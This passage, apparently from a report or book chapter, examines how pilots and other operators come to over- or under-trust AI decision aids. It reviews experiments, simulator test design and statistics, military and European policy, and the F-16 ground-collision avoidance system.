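A designer can remove even the single click by placing the source data next to the recommendation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI's research help people judge facts. Paid online raters decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Separate groups of about 70 raters saw different parts of this output.

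The main results cover 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided raters when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% correct compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, despite warnings in several places in the interface that the information could mislead.

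The quotations came word for word from web pages, so they could be useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, just as an airport notice is still useful when the planner misreads it.

However, the quotations no longer helped in a later round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A team that tests a display on newcomers should therefore test it again on experienced users.

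### Asking for the person's own judgment first

If pilots choose an airport before seeing the planner's choice, they have something to compare it with. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses interrupt quick, habitual diagnoses. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people.

Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer alone before they saw the advice, click a button to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

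| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The extra steps recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. But overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people made less use of good advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time if its advice appeared at once and about 67% with an extra step. Per 100 recommendations, the extra steps prevented about 4 acceptances of wrong advice but also lost about 4 correct answers. They are worthwhile only if accepting bad advice does more harm than refusing good advice.

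The three kinds of extra step did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a pause. People also disliked the extra steps less than later summaries tend to suggest. Their average willingness to use the system was 3.62 out of 5 with an extra step and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. However, participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse on wrong advice, and they found the extra steps more complex.

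*AI, Take the Wheel* reports a more realistic test, held at trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team agreed on an answer to each bonus question, then saw suggestions from two AI systems and could change its answer. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in only 1.7% of opportunities, and failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9%.

Teams often failed to catch their mistake when one AI gave the same wrong answer as they did and the other gave the right one. In these cases, they missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. A pilot who has already committed to an airport might likewise treat any sign of agreement as proof. Every team answered before seeing the suggestions, so we can't tell from the tournaments how much answering first helped.

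### Support that questions the pilot's plan

Pilots may resist being asked to judge an AI system during an emergency. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed professional pilots about two mock-ups of a diversion aid. One ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set, and the other only pointed out facts worth noticing. The pilots said they wouldn't trust such a tool blindly, but they also rejected deliberately calibrating their trust at the moment of decision. They regarded a diversion as a process that starts in normal flight, when they already think about where they could land.

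*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) then tested both kinds of support with 32 airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The planner recommended Hanover, which is nearby and has good ground connections. But it had no traffic data, so it couldn't account for the many other Hamburg flights that would also divert there.

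| What the pilots saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| A table of airports with weather, runways and fuel | 1 of 8 |
| The table with recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| The table with hints, from normal flight onwards | 4 of 8 |
| Hints in normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The increase over the plain table was statistically significant only for recommendations alone. The difference between 6 of 8 and 3 of 8 could easily be due to chance (one-sided p ≈ 0.16), so the case for combining hints with recommendations is weak.

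The hints themselves were also flawed because they coloured slightly wet runways red, including Berlin's. Pilots considered the wet runway harmless but found the colour hard to ignore, and some viewed Hanover more favourably because of it.

Two pilots in the recommendations group did think of the traffic, and both were among the three who ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. The sample is small, but this is consistent with the argument for letting pilots reason first. Some pilots suggested showing recommendations only after the crew has decided, much as a good captain lets the first officer speak first. Others wanted the system to remind them of criteria they had forgotten.

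A system built on the second suggestion would criticise the pilot's plan instead of proposing one. The interview study describes a flight from Crete to Hanover whose landing gear did not fully retract, which increased fuel consumption. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, but ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway. A useful critique of that plan would have been "With the gear down, fuel runs out before Vienna," which the captain could have checked against the fuel gauge.

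A critique can also prompt pilots to ask a question that the software can't answer. A planning tool without traffic data could still display "Other Hamburg flights may be going to Hanover. Ask air traffic control." The main drawbacks are that pilots have to enter their plan and may take the absence of a critique as approval.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulator study, some pilots relaxed the planner's criteria until it recommended the airport they already preferred, then took this as confirmation. One pilot who couldn't get that recommendation thought further about his choice, which is what a critique should prompt. An interface could keep a visible record of the criteria the pilot has relaxed, so that the resulting recommendation doesn't look like independent support for the pilot's choice.

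Simply presenting arguments for both sides may achieve little. Jain and colleagues gave one group of raters two AI arguments, one that a sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. These raters did about as well as unaided raters whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, perhaps because they ignored both arguments.

### Stating the limits in advance

Manuals and training courses often list what a system can't do. This is easy, but the evidence that it changes decisions is weak. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports an experiment in which 418 British adults rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each received one of five introductions. The most candid one showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's answer.

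Compared with an introduction without examples, this one affected people's trust ratings for individual cases but not their overall trust in the system. It reliably changed how closely those ratings matched the AI's actual performance in only about half of the comparisons. The set of cases each person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated those ratings were, while the introduction explained about 3%.

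That contrast arises partly because calibration was measured as the distance between a person's rating and the AI's performance. The AI performed better on some sets than on others, so people who answered "70%" every time would have seemed better calibrated on some sets. In the ratings themselves, the cases and the introduction mattered about equally (6% and 5%).

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but participants never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The experiment also measured only ratings, and participants never had to accept or refuse advice.

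In the diversion study, the experimenters told all the pilots before the scenarios that the AI considered nothing outside the table. Traffic was not in the table, yet six of the eight pilots with recommendations overlooked it. With only a general statement of limits, pilots have to work out under pressure which missing factor matters in the current situation. Showing "Traffic at Hanover: not included" beside the recommendation when a large airport closes would identify that factor for them.

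### Practice on cases where the system fails

Training could make pilots more likely to suspect an error and to find it. Vasconcelos and colleagues included wrong suggestions in the practice mazes and told people immediately whether their answers were right. Since everyone got this practice, we can't tell from the experiments how much it helped. In the trivia tournaments, errors on bonus questions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, but teams may also have been getting used to the game.

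Skill at the task doesn't seem to be enough to catch wrong advice. Jain's practised raters had become much better at judging facts without the AI, but its verdicts still misled them. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about errors in reasoning.

Ordinary practice will rarely include the failures that matter most. If a planner misses a runway closure in one recommendation out of 100, a pilot who practises on 20 typical cases has only an 18% chance of seeing that mistake. Instructors therefore have to plant failures in the practice cases. If they make 5 of the 20 cases wrong, they should also tell pilots the real error rate, because a pilot who expects a 25% error rate from a planner with a 5% rate will reject too much good advice. Crews would need to repeat the training after software updates,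 which can introduce new kinds of failure.

### When the person can't judge the advice

All these measures assume that people who check the advice can tell when it is wrong. In the meal experiment, people who had to take an extra step rejected 52% of the wrong advice about ingredients, but about half of those rejections led to a different wrong answer. They had become more cautious without knowing enough to choose correctly.

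In the earlier example, one click was worthwhile because a check revealed 60% of errors. If the pilot can't interpret the data and catches only 10%, the average saving drops from 36 seconds to 6, which is no more than the time the click takes. Adding more source data won't help such a pilot.

Even an expert can't catch an error in the advice if the evidence contains the same error. If a faulty sensor reports good visibility, the pilot needs a second source, such as another crew that has just landed. Sometimes the most useful thing a display can add is who to ask. In the Hamburg scenario, some pilots said they would ask air traffic control about Hanover, and the experimenters then told them that Hanover was running out of capacity.

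### Seconds, minutes and hours

A pilot with only seconds to act can't make a separate plan or read an argument. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), Patton, Wickens and colleagues asked 128 people online to identify which of six moving ships was hunting or shadowing their own. Highlighting the most likely ship made them faster and more accurate, but adding a written reason beside the highlight helped little. Patton and colleagues suggest that reading may compete with a demanding task for attention. For decisions this fast, designers have to rely on automatic cross-checks and practice beforehand, and the display should use at most one mark to show a conflict.

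Pilots can do some of the checking before they have to make a decision. In another simulator scenario, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe. Several pilots who had received hints in normal flight already had an airport in mind. Pilots who got hints followed by recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than those who got recommendations alone, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The preparation helped less in the scenario where Hamburg closed, because pilots had mostly planned for an urgent landing.

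When a few minutes are available, the best choices seem to be showing source data beside the advice and warning about the factor missing from this case. The interface can also ask which airport the pilot prefers before showing its own choice, as long as the pilot can skip the question. A fixed wait is harder to justify, because someone handling six aircraft, as in Sadler's study, would lose 3 minutes if each recommendation required a 30-second wait.

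When people have hours to plan, as they might the day before a survey flight, they can make a complete plan of their own, compare it with the system's and ask for a critique of both. The person and the system should use separate weather and airspace data where they can, so that the two plans don't share errors.

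## Testing the interface before it is used

Published experiments can suggest a design for a diversion planner's interface, but their results conflict too often to guarantee that the finished design will work. The developer has to test it in a simulator and measure separately how often pilots accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

### Planning the test

The test participants should be the people who will use the planner. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) lists several groups whose trust an autonomous system needs, including its promoters, its engineers and testers, and its operators. Engineers who built the planner know where its data come from and may catch errors that an airline captain would miss, so their test results can't stand in for the captain's.

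If two pilots will share the display, the developer should test it with pairs. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022), teams of two students worked with a software agent. When the agent communicated less, the students' trust in each other also fell.

The developer then plants several kinds of errors, because a display that exposes one kind may hide another. Some scenarios should also make good advice easy to reject, as in the last two rows of this invented set.

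| Planted situation | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The weather report is two hours old, and fog has since closed the recommended airport | Refuse |
| The planner calculates fuel as if the landing gear were up, but it is stuck down | Refuse |
| The planner has no data on a fuel shortage at the recommended airport, where the aircraft must refuel | Ask the airport, then refuse |
| The chosen airport closes after the pilot accepts it, and the planner gives no alert | Notice and replan |
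| The wind data are wrong, but the recommended airport is still the best | Accept |
| The planner passes over the nearest airport for a good reason that isn't obvious | Accept |

Before the test, a few experienced captains should be given all the facts of each scenario and independently choose the right airport. If they disagree, the developer can't use that scenario to judge whether a pilot was right to refuse the recommendation, but can still use it to study how pilots reason.

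For every recommendation, the simulator should record whether the pilot accepted it, what they chose instead if they didn't, what information they opened before deciding and how long they took. Pilots can also rate their workload after each flight. Suppose the system recommends an airport based on an old weather report. One pilot may reject the recommendation because they found the old report, and another because they happened to prefer a different airport. The record of what each pilot opened helps tell these cases apart, which matters because only the first pilot is likely to reject bad advice again.

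The developer should compare the new display with the one pilots use now, and with no planner, since pilots might do worse with a planner's advice than on their own. Each pilot should see a given fault only once, because they will remember it. The developer can rotate the faults so that every fault appears with every display across the group.

Testers should tell pilots whether they were right only if the pilots would also find out in service. Otherwise the test may overstate how well they would do.

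### Pass marks and sample sizes

The developer should set the pass marks before seeing any results, to avoid choosing marks that the favourite display happens to meet. The marks can be based on the risk the airline will accept. Suppose 2% of the planner's recommendations are wrong, and the airline can tolerate pilots accepting one wrong recommendation for every 1,000 the planner makes. Pilots can then miss at most 5% of the wrong ones, because 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The test also needs a minimum rate at which pilots accept correct recommendations, since pilots who refused everything would meet the first mark.

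Small tests can't establish much about either mark. Suppose pilots refuse 18 of 25 wrong recommendations, or 72%. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, gives the 95% confidence interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If pilots refuse bad advice 72% of the time in a sample of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 86%. Their true refusal rate with the display could be barely above half or as high as six in seven.

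To show with 95% confidence that pilots miss fewer than 5% of the system's wrong recommendations, the developer needs to test them on about 60 independent wrong recommendations, with none missed. If pilots missed 5%, the chance of their catching all n would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 59.

A good display can often fail that standard. If pilots' true miss rate is only 1%, they still have a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59 errors. The developer can allow one or two misses if the test is longer and the plan says so in advance.

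| Misses allowed | Wrong recommendations needed | Chance of passing if pilots truly miss 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

Independent results are difficult to get because each pilot contributes several. Twelve pilots who each see five errors produce 60 results, but a careless pilot may miss several of the five. A common correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of results per pilot and r is how strongly one pilot's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.2, the 60 results are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots each observed 24 uncrewed aircraft, some reliable and some not. With the same r, those 312 observations would be equivalent to about 56 independent ones.

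Pilots who get five wrong recommendations in an hour will also start looking for errors. A test can avoid both problems by recruiting 60 pilots and giving each of them 20 recommendations, one of them wrong. At three minutes per recommendation, each pilot needs an hour in the simulator. This gives 60 independent failures at an error rate of 5%, which is much closer to the planner's real rate of 2% than the 25% rate when each pilot gets five errors.

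Most developers cannot recruit 60 airline pilots for each kind of error, so they should probably reserve the strictest pass mark for errors that could kill people. Even a large test of subtle errors would probably end in failure. In the vehicle-choice experiments by Gegoff and Tatasciore, people accepted between a quarter and a third of the wrong advice, although many participants were students. If pilots do as badly with some kind of planner error, the developer has to prevent that error in the software or restrict where the planner may be used.

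Comparing two displays takes more data still. If pilots refuse 72% of wrong advice with one display and 84% with another, the developer needs this many wrong recommendations per display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.72 × 0.28 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.12² ≈ 183

Having every pilot use both displays can reduce this number, because it removes some of the variation between pilots.

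### What each measure of trust misses

The pass marks above depend only on behaviour, but researchers also measure trust because it may help explain that behaviour or warn of mistakes before they happen.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after the flight | Overall attitude to the system | Changes during the flight, and whether the system deserved the trust |
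| Single rating, repeated in flight | Changes in attitude from minute to minute | Which part of the system the pilot trusts or doubts |
| Gaze | Where the pilot looks, and for how long | Whether the pilot understood it |
| Heart and brain signals | Arousal and mental effort | What caused them |
| Behaviour | Accepting, refusing, checking and taking over | The pilot's reasons |

Two people can give the same answers on a trust questionnaire for different reasons and then behave differently, and a questionnaire that produces only a total score could hide the difference in their reasons. Eloy and colleagues describe an experiment by Hussein and others with a simulated swarm of drones. People who trusted the swarm mainly for its reliability relied on it more and refused its recommendations less often, while those who trusted it for its transparency correctly refused more of them.

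Asking pilots to rate their trust repeatedly can show when it changes, but a rating from 1 to 5 can't be compared directly with the system's accuracy. A rating of 4 might mean that the pilot expects 80% of the advice to be right, or 95%. The developer could instead ask, "Of the next ten recommendations, how many will be right?" If pilots answer nine and the planner gets seven right in those conditions, they overtrust it by two recommendations in ten. However, asking this every minute would interrupt the pilot and might make them doubt the planner more than usual.

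Gaze recordings alone can't distinguish trust from complacency, as with the Army aviators in Vogl's study, so they are more useful when the test includes a planted fault, such as a recommendation based on an old weather report. If a pilot accepts the recommendation, the recording can show whether they never looked at the report's time or looked but missed the problem. The first suggests moving the time closer to the recommendation, and the second suggests changing the wording.

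Researchers could in principle measure trust from brain signals instead of asking people about it. Eloy and colleagues used a headcap that shines infrared light into the head to measure changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Using data from the 15 seconds before a decision, they found it feasible to predict whether a person would trust the agent. But their 38 participants were all students, and some of the brain regions also respond to mental effort. An interface test also has less need for such a prediction, because the simulator records the decision itself a few seconds later.

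In a review of trust measures, Ficke concludes that no single approach captures trust across different tasks and proposes combining several. The measures shouldn't count equally when approving an interface, though, because a good questionnaire score can't make up for pilots accepting wrong recommendations.

### An F-16 simulator and a score that was sometimes wrong

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) combined most of these measures in one experiment. The 28 participants sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Fourteen were military pilots who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and the other fourteen had little or no flying experience.

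Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, classifying five radar contacts in each as real targets or decoys. The tablet combined the sensor data from the four aircraft into a confidence score from 0 to 100%, and participants had to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. An experimenter could make the score misleading for any contact. Participants could check the score by opening the data from each aircraft, and after every decision a report on the tablet showed whether the contact was a real target or a decoy.

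A scale on the tablet let participants rate their trust from 1 to 5 at any time, and it blinked if they hadn't done so for 45 seconds. The scale came from earlier work by Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues on supervising drones in a search-and-rescue task. Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire after each mission.

Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions with mostly good scores and 2.37 in the two with mostly bad ones. People noticed the difference, but we can't tell from these averages whether they trusted the system the right amount.

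Scielzo and Lin also describe two of the missions inconsistently. In their text, mission 3 had three good scores followed by two bad ones, and mission 4 had only bad scores. In their table, mission 3 had only bad scores, and mission 4 had two good ones followed by three bad ones. The text is more likely to be correct, because average trust was 3.82 for missions 2 and 3 but 2.37 for missions 1 and 4. If the text is right, 8 of 10 scores were good in the first pair and 2 of 10 in the second. If the table is right, the counts were 5 and 4, which could hardly explain such a large difference in trust.

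Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy early in a mission anchored trust, which then changed little when accuracy changed. Trust did not differ significantly between mission 3, which started well and got worse, and mission 2, where every score was good. It also did not differ significantly between mission 1, which started with three bad scores and ended with two good ones, and mission 4.

A participant who adjusted their trust sensibly after every report, without anchoring, would produce much the same pattern of averages. Suppose trust always equalled the share of scores that had been good so far in the mission. In mission 3, that share after each report would be 100%, 100%, 100%, 75% and 60%, an average of 87%. In mission 1, it would be 0%, 0%, 0%, 25% and 40%, an average of 13%. The other two missions would average 100% and 0%. To show anchoring, Scielzo and Lin would have to compare ratings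 after the last two reports, but the comparisons they present are between whole missions.

If early accuracy anchors trust, a developer should plant some errors early in a test flight and others after a long run of good advice. Pilots would be most likely to miss the later ones.

### What the F-16 study can't show about an interface

Participants followed fewer recommendations in the missions with bad scores, which is appropriate, but they also classified fewer contacts correctly. With only two options, refusing a wrong recommendation would have given the right answer, so the drop in correct classifications suggests that they still followed some of the bad advice. Scielzo and Lin report one compliance figure for each mission, which for mission 3 combines good advice that participants should have followed with bad advice that they should have refused.

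Questionnaire responses were moderately correlated with accuracy (0.41) and compliance (0.48), while the trust ratings had no significant correlation with either. Scielzo and Lin nevertheless write in their discussion that both measures were related to performance. The questionnaire result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because good scores both gave people a reason to trust the system and helped them classify contacts. Trust and accuracy would therefore rise together across missions even if trust had no effect on accuracy.

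The heart data were worse. The simulator's metal shell interrupted the wireless signal from the wrist sensors, and mistakes in the procedure left usable data only for pilots. Scielzo and Lin compared heart rate within 30 seconds of a truth report with heart rate at other times. The average changes were −0.03 and −0.01 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. The difference was statistically significant but only 0.07 standard deviations. Assuming bell curves and equal numbers of both kinds of reading, someone guessing from a single reading whether it was taken near a report would be right about 51% of the time. Even a larger difference would have shown only that pilots reacted to news about their decisions, not that the reaction reflected trust.

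The truth reports make the results harder to apply to real missions, because a pilot who attacks a radar site may not learn for hours whether it was a decoy. The trust averages also gave more weight to ratings made soon after a report, so they could not be calculated the same way without reports.

Both researchers work for CAE USA, the simulation company that funded the study, and they were evaluating a rating scale that Scielzo had helped validate. This doesn't invalidate the results, but a test by an independent group would carry more weight.

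Everyone used the same tablet, which is the biggest limitation for a designer. The experiment varied the accuracy of the score and whether participants also had to avoid hostile boats, so it shows that trust responds to accuracy. The same simulator could test an interface if half the missions displayed the individual sensor data beside the score and the other half showed them only after a tap. The main measure would be the number of decoys attacked with each version.

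### Trust measurement in Air Combat Evolution

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. In the programme's scenario, software flies a dogfight while the pilot manages the wider battle. The programme aims to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust", according to DARPA's *ACE*. Increasing pilots' trust helps calibrate it only when they trust the software too little.

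*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) outlines one method, in which a pilot works on a mission commander's task during a partly automated dogfight. An eye tracker in the helmet shows how the pilot divides attention between the two. The idea is presumably that a pilot who distrusts the software will keep looking back at the fight.

The company SoarTech led early work on modelling pilots' trust from physiological data and how the pilots interacted with the system. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) calls comparing that trust with the software's capability the "next step". In slides from 2022, Taylor proposes having a third party rate the dogfight software based on its performance in similar situations.

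Pilots in the programme also flew real L-29 jet trainers, with cockpit sensors that gave "clues as to whether the pilot is trusting the AI", according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA planned trust-calibration flights for later that year in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software had already flown.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, report an experiment partly funded by the programme. Pilots did other combat tasks during live manoeuvres while software appeared to control the aircraft. They performed better, trusted the automation more and had a lower workload when a system helped them divide their attention. These gains are useful, but a developer would also need to know how many of the automation's mistakes pilots noticed with and without the system.

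Another possible measure is how often pilots switch the AI off. Javorsek proposes that the Air Force track hours per disengagement, adapting the miles per disengagement used for self-driving cars. This is easy to collect, but it depends on the pilot's behaviour as well as the software's quality. Suppose the software makes a serious mistake every 10 hours. A pilot who catches every mistake will record 10 hours per disengagement, while one who catches one in five will record 50, which looks better only because the pilot missed errors.

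A record without disengagements is ambiguous. Edwards Air Force Base reports that safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the X-62A's dogfights. The AI may have flown well throughout, but the safety pilots' trust remains untested because it matters most when the software fails. Deliberately introducing faults would test that trust, but doing so in an aircraft would require strict safety limits.

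Javorsek also cites an estimate that it takes 275 million miles of driving to prove a self-driving car at least as trustworthy as a human driver, and asks how many flight hours the Air Force has. Flight hours are also too scarce for testing how pilots respond to software mistakes. A pilot may fly for a long time before good software makes a mistake, while a simulator can produce 60 in a week.

The need for such tests is growing. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights of an ordinary F-16 that its pilot can switch between human and AI control. The pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the AI, and complacency is the main danger in this kind of job.

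### What American military policy requires

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09), requires interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators" and give "transparent feedback", so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. It also requires the underlying technology to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

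Scharre (2023) notes that the last of these requirements is new and connects it with the poor explainability of deep neural networks. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had asked for "traceable" rather than "transparent" feedback.

These clauses set no minimum for how many wrong recommendations operators must catch. The F-16 tablet could clearly show the status of every sensor while its users continued to attack decoys. The phrase "appropriate decisions" comes closest to the goal of matching operators' reliance to the system's ability, and testers could measure this by counting the targets and decoys that operators attack when using the interface.

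The interface clause also applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, not to a diversion planner or a survey drone. The boundaries of that category are disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

Testing only whether operators accept or refuse advice may become too narrow as military practice changes. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine, in which the military envisions systems where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If operators become monitors, the test has to measure whether they notice a wrong action and stop it in time. A system that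 acts 10 seconds after announcing a planned action fails if operators need 15 seconds to recognise a mistake, however clear its display is.

A presidential memorandum from June 2026 also focuses on the machine, calling for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). But an operator can still overtrust a system with all four properties.

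Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a defence centre established in 2023 to find ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy. As part of that effort, an Army laboratory was assigned to develop standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. Hobbs and colleagues similarly propose a readiness scale for spacecraft that rates trust separately from technical maturity, so that a planner couldn't pass just because its software was mature.

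### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the relevant body for civil aircraft in Europe. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that works with them as a team. A planner that recommends airports would normally count as assistance. The paper defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness and opened the proposal for comment.

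The definition is more specific than the American wording, especially about detail and timing, but it describes the information, not what pilots do with it. Gegoff's participants often accepted wrong advice even when the evidence against it was on the screen. A developer seeking approval could supplement the description of the display with counts from the simulator, including how many errors of each kind the pilots saw, how many they accepted and how much good advice they refused.

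## What systems in service have shown

A simulator test can include only the faults its designers thought to plant. In service, pilots meet other faults, hear about them from colleagues and get used to the system over years. Evidence from service is less controlled than evidence from an experiment, but it comes from people whose lives, or whose passengers' lives, depended on the automation.

### An F-16 system that takes the controls

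According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots has been flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented or may have passed out in a tight turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, when the predicted path meets the terrain, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The US Air Force began installing the system in its F-16s in 2013, and pilots can switch it off.

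*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots who knew the system well. Its designers had ranked three principles: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid the ground. It makes sense to rank avoiding the ground last, because pilots would switch off a system they found a nuisance, and it could not save them while it was off.

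To find out what counts as a nuisance, the engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up by hand at the last moment they felt comfortable with. The time between that moment and the last possible moment to recover is the "nuisance budget". If the software acts within that time, the aircraft misses the ground and the pilot doesn't feel that the system interfered too early.

Earlier designs used height to decide when to act. An aircraft 150 metres above the last recovery point reaches it in 1.5 seconds when diving at 100 metres per second, but in 7.5 seconds when descending at 20. A system that acted at a fixed height would therefore annoy pilots by acting too early in shallow descents, or act too late in steep ones. The test pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms.

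The pilot's head-up display adds one cue, a pair of chevrons that move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point where the software will take over. The chevrons pass the test for a useful display item because they look different when a manoeuvre is near.

### How F-16 pilots came to trust it

Front-line pilots needed more persuading. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes fierce resistance to the system despite its potential to save lives. Lyons's *Trust Research in AFRL* (2021) summarises surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018.

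| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Had experienced an activation | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |
| Trust | Varied widely, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high among all groups |
| Main difficulty | Early errors and confusion about how it worked | A new kind of nuisance activation | The same nuisance, with a fix on the way |

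In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and some units flew with it switched off. Attitudes changed in the second year, when a video circulated of the system saving a student pilot. By the third year the video was "kind of legendary", and the system was part of the pilot curriculum. Pilots had also practised with a function that let them trigger an automatic recovery themselves, so the manoeuvre felt familiar.

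The chevrons alone can't explain this growth in trust. They were there throughout, and pilots liked them in the first year, when trust was still moderate at best. The main change was in what pilots knew from training, colleagues' stories and their own flights. The display probably helped pilots make sense of that experience, since they found the chevrons more predictable as they learned.

Nuisance activations did less damage than the link between false alarms and disuse would suggest. Lyons attributes this to pilots being able to understand and predict them, and to keep some control. In the first-year interviews for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), pilots blamed faults on hardware and kept a healthy scepticism, and activations didn't harm the system's reputation. A pilot who knows that a faulty sensor caused an unwanted pull-up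 has a reason to keep trusting the software.

The third survey reached only about half as many pilots as the first, and trust would have appeared to rise if sceptics had stopped answering. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. That is strong evidence that the system works, but the count comes from the manufacturer and leaves out any crashes that happened while the system was off.

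### When pilots find another use for a cue

Lyons and colleagues worried that the chevrons might encourage riskier flying. A pilot who can see exactly how much room is left may use more of it. Ho and colleagues later found, unexpectedly, that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations. By the third year, according to Lyons's summary, pilots were using them in strafing, where they dive at a target on the ground and have to pull out in time.

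The summary presents this as a benefit, and it may be one, since the chevrons could prompt a pilot fixated on a target to pull out earlier. But *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) reports that drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster and followed other cars more closely, and strafing pilots might likewise dive lower. The interviews and surveys cannot settle the question, but flight recordings could, by showing how close pilots came to an activation before and after they started using the cue.

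Riskier flying is unlikely to cancel the whole benefit. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of past accidents of this kind. If the system fails to prevent 2%, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many dangerous situations to crash as often as before. With ten times as many, crashes would still be 80% below the old level. This assumes that the system works equally well in the new situations, which is doubtful if pilots deliberately fly closer to its limits.

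### The 737 MAX: software that crews didn't know about

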